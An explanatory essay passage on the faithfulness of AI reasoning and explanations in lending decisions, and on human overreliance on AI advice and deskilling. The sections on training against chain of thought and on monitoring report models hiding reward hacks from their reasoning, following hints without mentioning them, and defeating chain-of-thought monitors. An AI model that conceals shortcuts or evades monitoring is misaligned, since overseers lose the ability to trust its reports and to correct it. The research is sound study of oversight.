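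This supports the argument of Emmons and colleagues that reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it. The experiment cannot show whether the models were unable to decode the harder hints silently or became less willing to follow a hint once they had spelled it out. Most models needed to write out multiplications of large numbers, but Opus 4.8 barely did. Encouragingly, models often wrote out the working even for hints they could have decoded silently. However, Dhoot and colleagues point out that a habit a model does not need could disappear with further training.

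It is uncertain how far these results apply to a bank, because an exam question with a planted answer is not much like a loan file. It is also unclear from the study whether the researchers had the closed models' full reasoning or only summaries, which could omit a mention of the hint. The distinction between simple and complex influences still matters for lending, because the influences that people worry about most in decisions about other people, such as a foreign surname or a poor neighbourhood, resemble the simple hint. They require no calculation, so a model can use them without writing them down.

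A bank could run its own version of the test by adding a note to past applications saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, then counting how often the recommendation changes and how often the reasoning mentions the manager. It could also test the effect of swapping applicants' surnames in the same way. If the recommendation changes but the written reasons still mention only income, the bank should not send those reasons to anyone.

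### What happened when training penalised the reasoning

Developers improve models by having them attempt many tasks and rewarding good results. Models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, such as writing code that passes a test but does not work. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model's chain of thought often describes the shortcut explicitly, so developers may want to penalise the model whenever such a description appears.

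Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning in a small training run, which was not part of any released model. The company described the accident in October 2026, when Dragan and Popa (2026) presented its safety work on a new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

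Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, an increase in line with the signs in its solutions. By those percentages, the number of shortcuts it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone who tracked only the wording of its reasoning would have reported a great improvement. The penalty may not have caused the extra hacking, since hacking can become more common as training goes on. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grading did not cover the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

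In general, a model can avoid a penalty on its explanation by changing the explanation without changing its behaviour. If a bank docked its clerks' pay for every mistake they reported, they would soon report fewer, and the bank could no longer use the reports to tell how many mistakes they were making. Similarly, once training rewards reasoning for looking good, good-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

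Anthropic has had such accidents too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least its second such incident. It is less clear how much harm a small amount of exposure does. Google's run shows that the effect can be large, but it was one small run with direct pressure on the reasoning.

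Training that doesn't directly target a model's reasoning may also change it. Dhoot and colleagues tested successive training stages of OLMo-3, whose developer publishes its intermediate versions, by planting hints that suggested an answer. After training to imitate example answers, the model often worked out the correct answer, noted that the hinted answer was different, and wrote that it would give the hinted answer anyway. It failed to acknowledge the hint in 43% of the cases where it followed it. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, that figure was 57%, and the model tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. It also became less likely to follow hints during this stage, so an evaluator who measured only how often it followed them would have missed that it disclosed their influence less often when it did.

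Training can also make models more open about their reasoning. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first taught a model to acknowledge hints that influenced it, then trained it on tasks that rewarded it for exploiting hints. Afterwards, only 6% of its responses were undetected hacks, compared with 88% for a model that skipped the first step. The model still exploited hints, but it mentioned them 94% of the time. This result is promising for monitoring, but an auditor would also want to know whether the model mentions hints that had no effect on it. If it always says a hint influenced it, the auditor can't use those statements to tell when one did.

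### Comparing the stated reasons with activity inside the model

Researchers can also test a stated reason by examining the calculations that produced the answer. To produce each token, a model computes a very large number of intermediate values. Researchers can record all of them, but working out what they mean is difficult.

Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers broke the model's internal activity into more readable components, traced how these influenced one another, and checked the result by altering some of them. They found two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that it had to end in 5, because 6 plus 9 does. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the one and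 then adding the tens. That method also gives the correct answer, but the model had not used it. It had presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain addition.

Tracing of this kind covers little of what models do. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a fraction of the model's calculation. Understanding how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. A loan file may run to thousands of words, and the bank may receive hundreds of applications a day.

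A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise one property from a model's internal values, such as whether the model is about to follow a hint. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin applied probes before the model had written any reasoning. These probes did as well as a monitor that read the entire chain of thought at predicting whether the model would use the hint. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor. The model's internal values therefore contained information about what would drive the answer before the model wrote any reasoning, and the written reasoning did not convey all of it.

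A probe can run on every case, but it detects only what it was trained to detect. A probe for planted hints would not reveal that the designer's postcode counted against her. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a method that aims to give more detail by translating the model's internal activity into words at each token of the reasoning. A classifier then uses these translations to detect where the written reasoning departs from the model's calculation. The method works across several datasets and model designs. But the translation is itself a kind of post hoc explanation, so it needs the same scrutiny as the others.

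These methods can currently show that a particular stated reason is false or warn of a known type of influence, but they cannot establish that the stated reasons are complete.

### Whether people should see the reasoning at all

Lack and colleagues conclude that asking models for user-facing reasons "should be actively discouraged". They argue that a chain of thought resembles a person thinking, with phrases about reconsidering evidence and revising assumptions, and so encourages readers to treat the system as something that understands. Many readers also overestimate how objective and capable machines are, and may defer to the text instead of checking it. The next section covers experiments on whether written explanations persuade people in this way.

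More faithful reasoning would not entirely remove the objection. Lack and colleagues note that readers may still accept a wrong answer even when its explanation is faithful. They would prefer people to rely on evidence about how well a tool performs, as doctors do with drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. They accept, however, that writing out steps can make answers more accurate and help developers moderate them.

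Developers also read their models' chains of thought to detect misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that this has been effective but warns that changes in training or larger models could undermine it. Google calls such monitoring one of its most effective techniques, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*. The review also quotes reasoning in which the model decides against a deceptive action because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. An overseer who saw only the model's good behaviour would not know that this was one of the reasons for it.

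Monitoring can tolerate unfaithful reasoning because a monitor doesn't need every chain of thought to be complete. At the end of Google's accidental training run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so a safety team reading thousands of chains of thought would soon discover that it was cheating. A mention of a bad reason is strong evidence of a problem, but its absence is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Rudin's objection to imperfect explanations still applies to the designer, who has only one refusal and cannot tell whether the explanation for it is misleading.

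Monitors also need regular testing. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually able to control what appears in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for it did not exist yet. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has an incentive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about persuading customers and patients and the other is about giving overseers a chance to catch problems. Still, a rule against ever showing reasons to users seems too broad. The user on Google's forum knew what the request was supposed to mean and could spot a misreading at once, and the designer could spot a wrong income figure. But she has no way to check a sentence such as "the overall profile suggests elevated risk", so the case for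 leaving out such sentences is much stronger.

A bank could therefore keep the full chain of thought for its auditors and show the designer the facts the model relied on, so she can correct them with a tax return. If the bank also runs the counterfactual test on her income, it should repeat the test several times, because a language model's answers can vary.

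## Whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors

Suppose a bank's AI recommends approving or refusing each loan, and an officer makes the final decision. Suppose also that the AI is right 80% of the time, and that the officer accepts 90% of its right recommendations and 70% of its wrong ones. Because there are only two options, she makes the right decision whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation. Out of 100 applications, she gets 72 right by accepting right recommendations (90% of 80) and 6 right by rejecting wrong ones (30% of 20), so 78% of her decisions are correct.

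The bank then adds a written explanation to each recommendation. The officer finds the explanations convincing and now accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 85% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 decisions, she gets 76 right by accepting good advice and 3 right by rejecting bad advice, for a total of 79%. Her overall accuracy has improved, but she catches only half as many of the AI's errors as before. The AI alone would have scored 80%, with or without explanations.

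In general, if the AI is right with probability p, and a person accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, then on a yes-or-no task

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

With p at 0.8, one extra percentage point of a offsets four extra points of b. If the AI had been right only 70% of the time, the same change in the officer's behaviour would have lowered the score from 72% to 71%. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how good the AI is, and it can rise without the person getting better at spotting mistakes. Researchers call accepting an AI's wrong output overreliance. An experiment has to report a and b separately to show whether explanations reduce it.

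### What explanations add on average

Most of the benefit people got from AI support came from the AI's predictions, not its explanations, according to Haag's meta-analysis, which pools the results of experiments from 27 articles. To compare different tasks, it expresses differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. People who received predictions with explanations outperformed people who had no support by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who received only predictions by just 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received both did better than about 70% of people with no support and about 54% of people with only predictions.

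Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as missing information about how researchers assigned people to groups. The reported gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which could easily be chance. The type of explanation made no significant difference, so a bank has little reason to expect better decisions from switching its officers from feature attributions to counterfactuals. An earlier analysis of nine articles by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found a gain of 0.07, which was not significant either.

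Explanations can change people's behaviour without changing these averages much. In the loan example, they halved the number of errors the officer caught, but accuracy changed by only one point.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Human-AI pairs performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to these results.

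The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Working together produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone where people were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, human review becomes less useful for accuracy as AI systems overtake people at more tasks, although a bank may have other reasons to keep a person in charge.

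Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In most of the experiments, participants never got feedback on whether their answers were correct, so they could not learn when the AI tended to be wrong. When participants got explanations but no feedback, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When they got both, the pair did better by 0.30, but the plausible range, −0.18 to 0.48, included zero.

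This is promising, but no study in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any groups with feedback, and those experiments may have differed in other ways that helped. Learning from feedback is also hard in lending, because it comes late for accepted applicants and never for refused ones.

### Acceptance of right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Experiments from 2026 looked for the same effect with text written by language models.

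In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice, and the researchers chose listings so that its advice was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second also saw two partial verdicts, one based on the photographs and the other on the technical data. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

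In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 answered correctly and four that it got wrong. Some students saw only ChatGPT-5's answers, while others also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 or by a human expert. The two experiments had very different results.

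| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% | 75% |
| Cars: with partial verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% | 75% |
| Cars: with explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% | 75% |
| Cars: with both | 77% | 35% | 67% | 75% |
| Logic: answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% | 60% |
| Logic: with expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% | 60% |
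| Logic: with AI's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% | 60% |

With the cars, every addition made people follow the AI more often, much as in the invented loan example. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was usually right, but everyone would have been more accurate still if they had accepted all of its advice. Across the groups, written explanations significantly increased how often people accepted right advice. People also rejected wrong advice less often, but that drop was small enough to be due to chance. The partial verdicts significantly increased acceptance of right advice and significantly reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 42% to 36%.

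The partial verdicts affected people's decisions only when the photographs and the technical data agreed, because people took agreement as confirmation. Disagreement had no effect, although showing it was one way the verdicts might have helped. The researchers had made the AI right equally often in both cases, so in this experiment agreement was not evidence that the AI was right. In practice, agreement between two sources may be a good sign, and following it would then be less of a mistake. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the partial verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the AI's reliability.

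On the logic questions, students given ChatGPT-5's explanations followed right answers more often and corrected more of the wrong ones, which is the pattern a useful explanation should produce. They outscored the AI by 13 points. But each group had only 20 students, and even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people choose the pattern of shapes that completes a grid. When the AI was wrong, students who read AI-written explanations answered correctly in 16% of cases. Those who saw the AI's probability for each option did so in 38%, though the differences between the groups could be due to chance. In a separate study, 27 students solved similar puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they saw an explanation.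 Their confidence did not change after the answer but rose after the explanation.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the tone of an explanation matters. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income, with predictions from GPT-4o. The explanations were neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive, and none changed accuracy compared with the prediction alone. Neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI, but acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations did not persuade people more, but did slow them down.

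This experiment is also some evidence against the idea that feedback makes explanations useful, because participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Perhaps 20 decisions were too few to learn from. Feedback may also have helped less because the facts on the screen are only loosely related to a student's grades or a stranger's income. Berger and colleagues themselves expect feedback to help less when outcomes are noisy.

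Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and trials with clinicians come later. A professional may know enough to recognize a bad explanation, or may be too busy to read it.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. This may explain why explanations helped with logic questions but not with car prices. For example, if an AI says only that a maze has a way out, people must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the route, they can trace it to check whether it crosses a wall.

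An explanation can meet this standard for one question and fail it for another that looks similar. If the AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm it quickly. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, which may say that the film was terrible. A drawn route shows that an exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest one. To confirm that, the person would also need to see the shortest routes to the other exits.

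Fok and Weld listed 29 earlier tests of AI explanations. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, predictions with a confidence score and no explanation had worked as well. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tests themselves, already knowing the results.

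On this account, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. If the AI cites a line in the freelance designer's tax return, the officer can compare it with the figure in the application, whether or not that line influenced the model. But the designer wants to know why the bank refused her, and a fact that played no part in the refusal would mislead her, even if it could be checked.

Much of a lending decision can't be verified when it is made, because nobody can look up whether someone will repay. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so accepting the advice is right once and wrong once, and no explanation could have helped a loan officer tell the two apart. They conclude that it is better to judge a person's reliance on an AI by whether the AI could be expected to do better than that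 person. An officer can still use an explanation to catch a wrong income figure or a misapplied rule, but not to foresee a default caused by bad luck.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

People may also decline to check an answer when they could. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the time and effort of checking, often without noticing, against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of trusting the AI. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as answering the question, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer.

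Five studies involving 731 people used mazes to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI's accuracy in choosing the right one was usually 80%. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In the first study, people without explanations accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Explanations didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers on easy or medium mazes, but they made it less common on hard ones, where tracing a path was far quicker than searching for it.

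In later studies, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. For example, a highlighted path is easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Overreliance also fell when participants earned more for correct answers. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

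The theory implies that people have good reason to check an AI's recommendations less as it becomes more accurate. Suppose an officer takes ten minutes to check a recommendation, and a check always reveals any error. If the AI is wrong in one case out of five, she spends 50 minutes on average for each error she finds. If it is wrong in one case out of fifty, she spends more than eight hours. Each remaining error still does as much harm to the applicant as before.

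Checking takes ten minutes of the officer's day, while the applicant bears most of the harm of a wrong refusal. The officer has even less reason to check if the bank measures its officers by the number of files they close. If the maze result on payment also applies here, rewarding officers for the errors they find would help, and so would putting the relevant page of the tax return beside each claim.

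### How well the two accounts fit

Fok and Weld's account fits the results for car prices and student grades. People cannot tell from a paragraph about mileage whether a price is too high, so they could only judge whether the paragraph was convincing. The ability to verify an answer does not by itself explain the maze results, because people could check the highlighted path in mazes of every size, but explanations reduced overreliance only on the hard ones. That favours the cost-benefit account, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes and did not find it. The theory predicts the direction of the effect but not the point at which people start to check.

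The results on the logic questions are harder to explain with Fok and Weld's account. They list an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that also used LSAT questions, and they classify its explanations as not letting people verify the answer. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that work, and these helped only a little, while ChatGPT-5's explanations of the same questions helped a lot. Whether people can verify an answer therefore depends on how the explanation is written as well as on the task. This makes the account more plausible but harder to test, because researchers may be tempted to wait until an explanation has helped before calling it verifiable.

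The visual puzzles raise a similar problem for the cost-benefit account, which predicts that explanations help most on hard tasks. The puzzles were very hard, since students without AI solved only about a quarter of them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers had to translate the words back into shapes, which takes effort. If that took as much effort as solving the puzzle, the result would fit the account. But the experiment did not measure the effort, so this explanation was also made after the fact.

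Both accounts probably describe part of what happens. An explanation has to make checking possible, and easy enough that people bother to do it. The best evidence for this comes from maze tasks in which every wrong explanation contained a visible flaw. But a language model that wrongly recommends refusing the designer may write an explanation with no visible flaw, such as a correct account of last year's income that leaves out her parental leave.

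### Answering before seeing the advice

A bank can also change what the officer has to do before she accepts the advice, instead of improving the explanation. Such attempts have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Interventions helped in seven of the studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

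In the best-known experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which were meant to make them think first. They had to choose an answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

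When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its advice right away chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases, so cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

It also made no difference to overall accuracy, which was 57% with cognitive forcing and 56% without. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, their accuracy must have fallen by nearly as much when it was right. A bank that keeps its officers to catch the AI's errors would see a clear benefit from cognitive forcing, but would miss it if it measured only overall accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than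 a 30-second wait.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to like and trust the AI less in the conditions where they corrected more of its errors. A bank that asks its officers which design they prefer may therefore choose the one with which they catch the fewest errors. When Buçinca and colleagues scored the whole task, including the choice of replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking did significantly better on the AI's mistakes with the forcing designs.

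Answering first has another drawback when the AI is the better judge. In the staged puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, students gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. When the two differed, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time and the most confident 36%. Confidence helps people reject wrong advice, but it also leads them to reject right advice. The students' final answers were correct on about half the puzzles, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time.

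A bank's main objection would probably be time, since an officer who has to reach her own decision on every file saves no work by having an AI. The bank could ask the officer to answer first only in doubtful cases. Cohen and colleagues used existing answers to the visual puzzles to calculate what would have happened if the AI had decided whenever it gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and the student had decided otherwise. Accuracy would have been 70%, compared with 61% for the students who saw the AI's probabilities and decided every case. They did not test this with new people. The method also depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is wrong, and ChatGPT-5's confidence in its wrong answers to the logic questions was often very high.

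Answering first does have an advantage that these accuracy figures don't measure. It records what the officer thought before she saw the recommendation, so an auditor can later see how often the AI changed her mind and whether it did so for the better, which a signature on the recommendation wouldn't show. But an officer in a hurry could still enter a careless first answer, and one who has delegated the work for years may no longer be able to give a good one.

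### Evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

A more radical change is for the AI to make no recommendation. Fok and Weld describe systems that set out evidence for and against several options and leave the choice to the person. In the designer's case, the AI might list her recovered income and clean repayment record as reasons to approve the loan, and last year's drop in income and the size of the loan as reasons to refuse it. With no recommendation to accept, the officer would have to weigh the evidence herself. This is meant to make her less likely to fix on one answer and look only for reasons to support it.

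Fok and Weld propose this but don't measure its effect. The closest evidence in the experiments above comes from Bansal and colleagues. According to Schemmer and colleagues' list of studies, some of their designs explained the AI's two leading answers instead of only the first. Overall, explanations in those experiments did not improve the pair's performance. But participants still received a recommendation, so the result doesn't settle what would happen without one.

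The drawbacks are easier to foresee. The officer has to read and check two sets of claims instead of one. She also loses the AI's judgement where it is better than hers, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that this loss could be large. The AI still chooses which evidence to list, so if it leaves out the parental leave, she will find the omission only if she opens the file.

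## What delegation does to people's ability to check

A loan officer who reviews an AI's recommendations can catch its mistakes only if she can still judge an application herself. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people in her position may lose that ability. Designers automate most of a job because machines do it more reliably, then keep a human operator to take over when the machine fails. The more reliable the machine is, the less the operator practices and the more her skills decline, yet she has to take over when conditions are abnormal and the job is hardest.

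Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, and that later generations would not have this experience. Similarly, a loan officer who decided loans for twenty years before the AI arrived knows what a suspicious file looks like, but one who starts next year may never decide a loan unaided.

Delegation can weaken checking in two ways. On a single application, the officer may accept the recommendation without forming her own view, even though she could. Over months or years, she may lose the ability to judge applications or never acquire it. A bonus for finding errors might persuade her to open the file, but it wouldn't restore a skill she had lost.

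### Accepting an answer without forming a view

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer uncritically. To find out how often people do this, they ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions that tempt people into a particular mistake. In the classic example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

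Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot answered 46% of the questions correctly. Those with it scored 71% when its answer was right and 32% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They also rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot.

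People with the chatbot averaged about 51% across both kinds of question, so even an AI that was wrong half the time slightly improved overall accuracy.

The researchers randomly assigned who had the chatbot and when it would be wrong, so the fall from 46% to 32% is an effect of the AI. It is less clear how much of that fall is surrender. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. But the chatbot's wrong answer was the one the question already tempted people to give, so some participants may have arrived at 10 cents themselves and then seen the same answer from the chatbot. Asking everyone for an answer before they consulted the chatbot would have separated these participants from those who adopted its answer without forming their own.

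Surrender also differs from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. An officer shows automation bias if she sees the designer's parental leave in the file and still defers to the recommendation. If she surrenders, she never checks why the designer's income dropped.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without these incentives. Their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose from 31% to 46%. However, the same people scored 64% on a question they answered without the chatbot, so its wrong answers still lowered their accuracy considerably. The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback helped, because everyone in the group received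 both, and someone using AI at work, such as a loan officer, may get neither.

An officer who can't judge a case can at least say so, which gives the bank a reason to look again. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to admit ignorance after receiving AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The study's AI was designed to be almost always wrong, so the effect of a usually reliable AI remains untested.

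### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability through relying on a system. The best-known evidence that it can happen to experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors spot adenomas. In these unaided examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

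*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one reason for concern about deskilling. It would be a large loss in a short time. But the study was observational, so it cannot establish that the arrival of AI caused the lower detection. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing their skill, and that might be easier to reverse.

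A randomised trial gives firmer evidence about how AI affects learning new skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. On a later quiz about the library, those with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it 67%. Because the assistant was assigned at random, the trial shows that access to it reduced what people learned, at least within one session.

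The quiz results also varied with how people used the assistant. The software engineer Osmani (2026) notes in *Cognitive Surrender* that those who had it write the code did especially badly, while those who asked it about concepts did not fall behind. This part of the result is only a correlation, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

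*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether people understand work they have just produced with AI. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short program by hand and another with a language model, and read only the description of a third. The researchers randomly varied which program was used for each task. They then planted errors in all three programs, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

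| Program | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 33 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 42 seconds |
| Unfamiliar | 66.9% | 87 seconds |

Because assignment was random, the difference between the first two rows is probably an effect of using AI, although the sample was small and the difference in time was only just statistically significant. Participants did much better with the AI-assisted program than with the unfamiliar one. Using AI saved about ten minutes of writing and added only thirty seconds to the search for errors, but participants missed 20% of the errors in the AI-assisted program, compared with 11.5% in the one they had written themselves.

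Both programs had passed the researchers' tests before the errors were added, so a reader could not have told from the finished code that its author understood one program less well than the other. Many participants did not notice the difference either, since 18 of the 33 who rated their understanding gave both programs the same rating. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially.

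This experiment measured knowledge of one program rather than programming skill. People who check decisions need both knowledge of the particular case and general skill. If the officer has an AI draft the reasons for a refusal, she may know those reasons less well than ones she wrote herself, even if she approved every sentence. Delegating more of the work may widen the gap. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who built a website with an AI agent knew substantially less about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

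### Measuring dependence and unaided skill

A bank that records only how often its officers and its AI reach the right decision together won't notice that the officers are losing their skill. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measures that would reveal it. If H is the officers' accuracy alone, A the AI's accuracy alone and T their accuracy together, the measures are

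gain = (T − max(H, A)) / max(H, A)

dependence = A / T

drift = (H later − H earlier) / time between the tests

The gain is positive if the officers and the AI together do better than either does alone. Measuring the drift requires testing the officers with the AI switched off, and the drift is negative if they do worse on these tests over time.

In an invented example, a bank tests its officers when it introduces the AI and again a year later.

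| | At the start | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 70% | 64% |
| AI alone | 80% | 80% |
| Officers with AI | 84% | 84% |

The gain is (0.84 − 0.80) / 0.80 = 0.05 both times, so the officers and the AI together still do 5% better than the AI alone. Dependence is 0.80 / 0.84, or about 0.95, which Di Santi and Florida classify as dominated by the AI. The drift is −0.06 a year. The bank's usual figure, 84%, has not changed, and only the drift shows that the officers have become worse at judging loans.

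The dependence measure is the weakest of the three. Whenever the AI is better than the officers alone, the gain equals 1 / dependence − 1, so the two numbers contain the same information. The ratio also doesn't show whose judgement the decisions rest on, because officers who scored 84% by themselves and ignored the AI completely would also get a dependence of 0.95. A bank would learn more by recording how often its officers change their minds after seeing a recommendation.

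Measuring drift is more useful but harder. If one officer decides 50 test files each time, chance alone will typically move her score by about nine points, which would hide a real fall of six. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the bank would need about 960 files in each test, so it would have to pool the results of many officers. It would also need to know the right answers, so it could use old loans with known outcomes or plant errors in files, as Oertel and colleagues did in programs.

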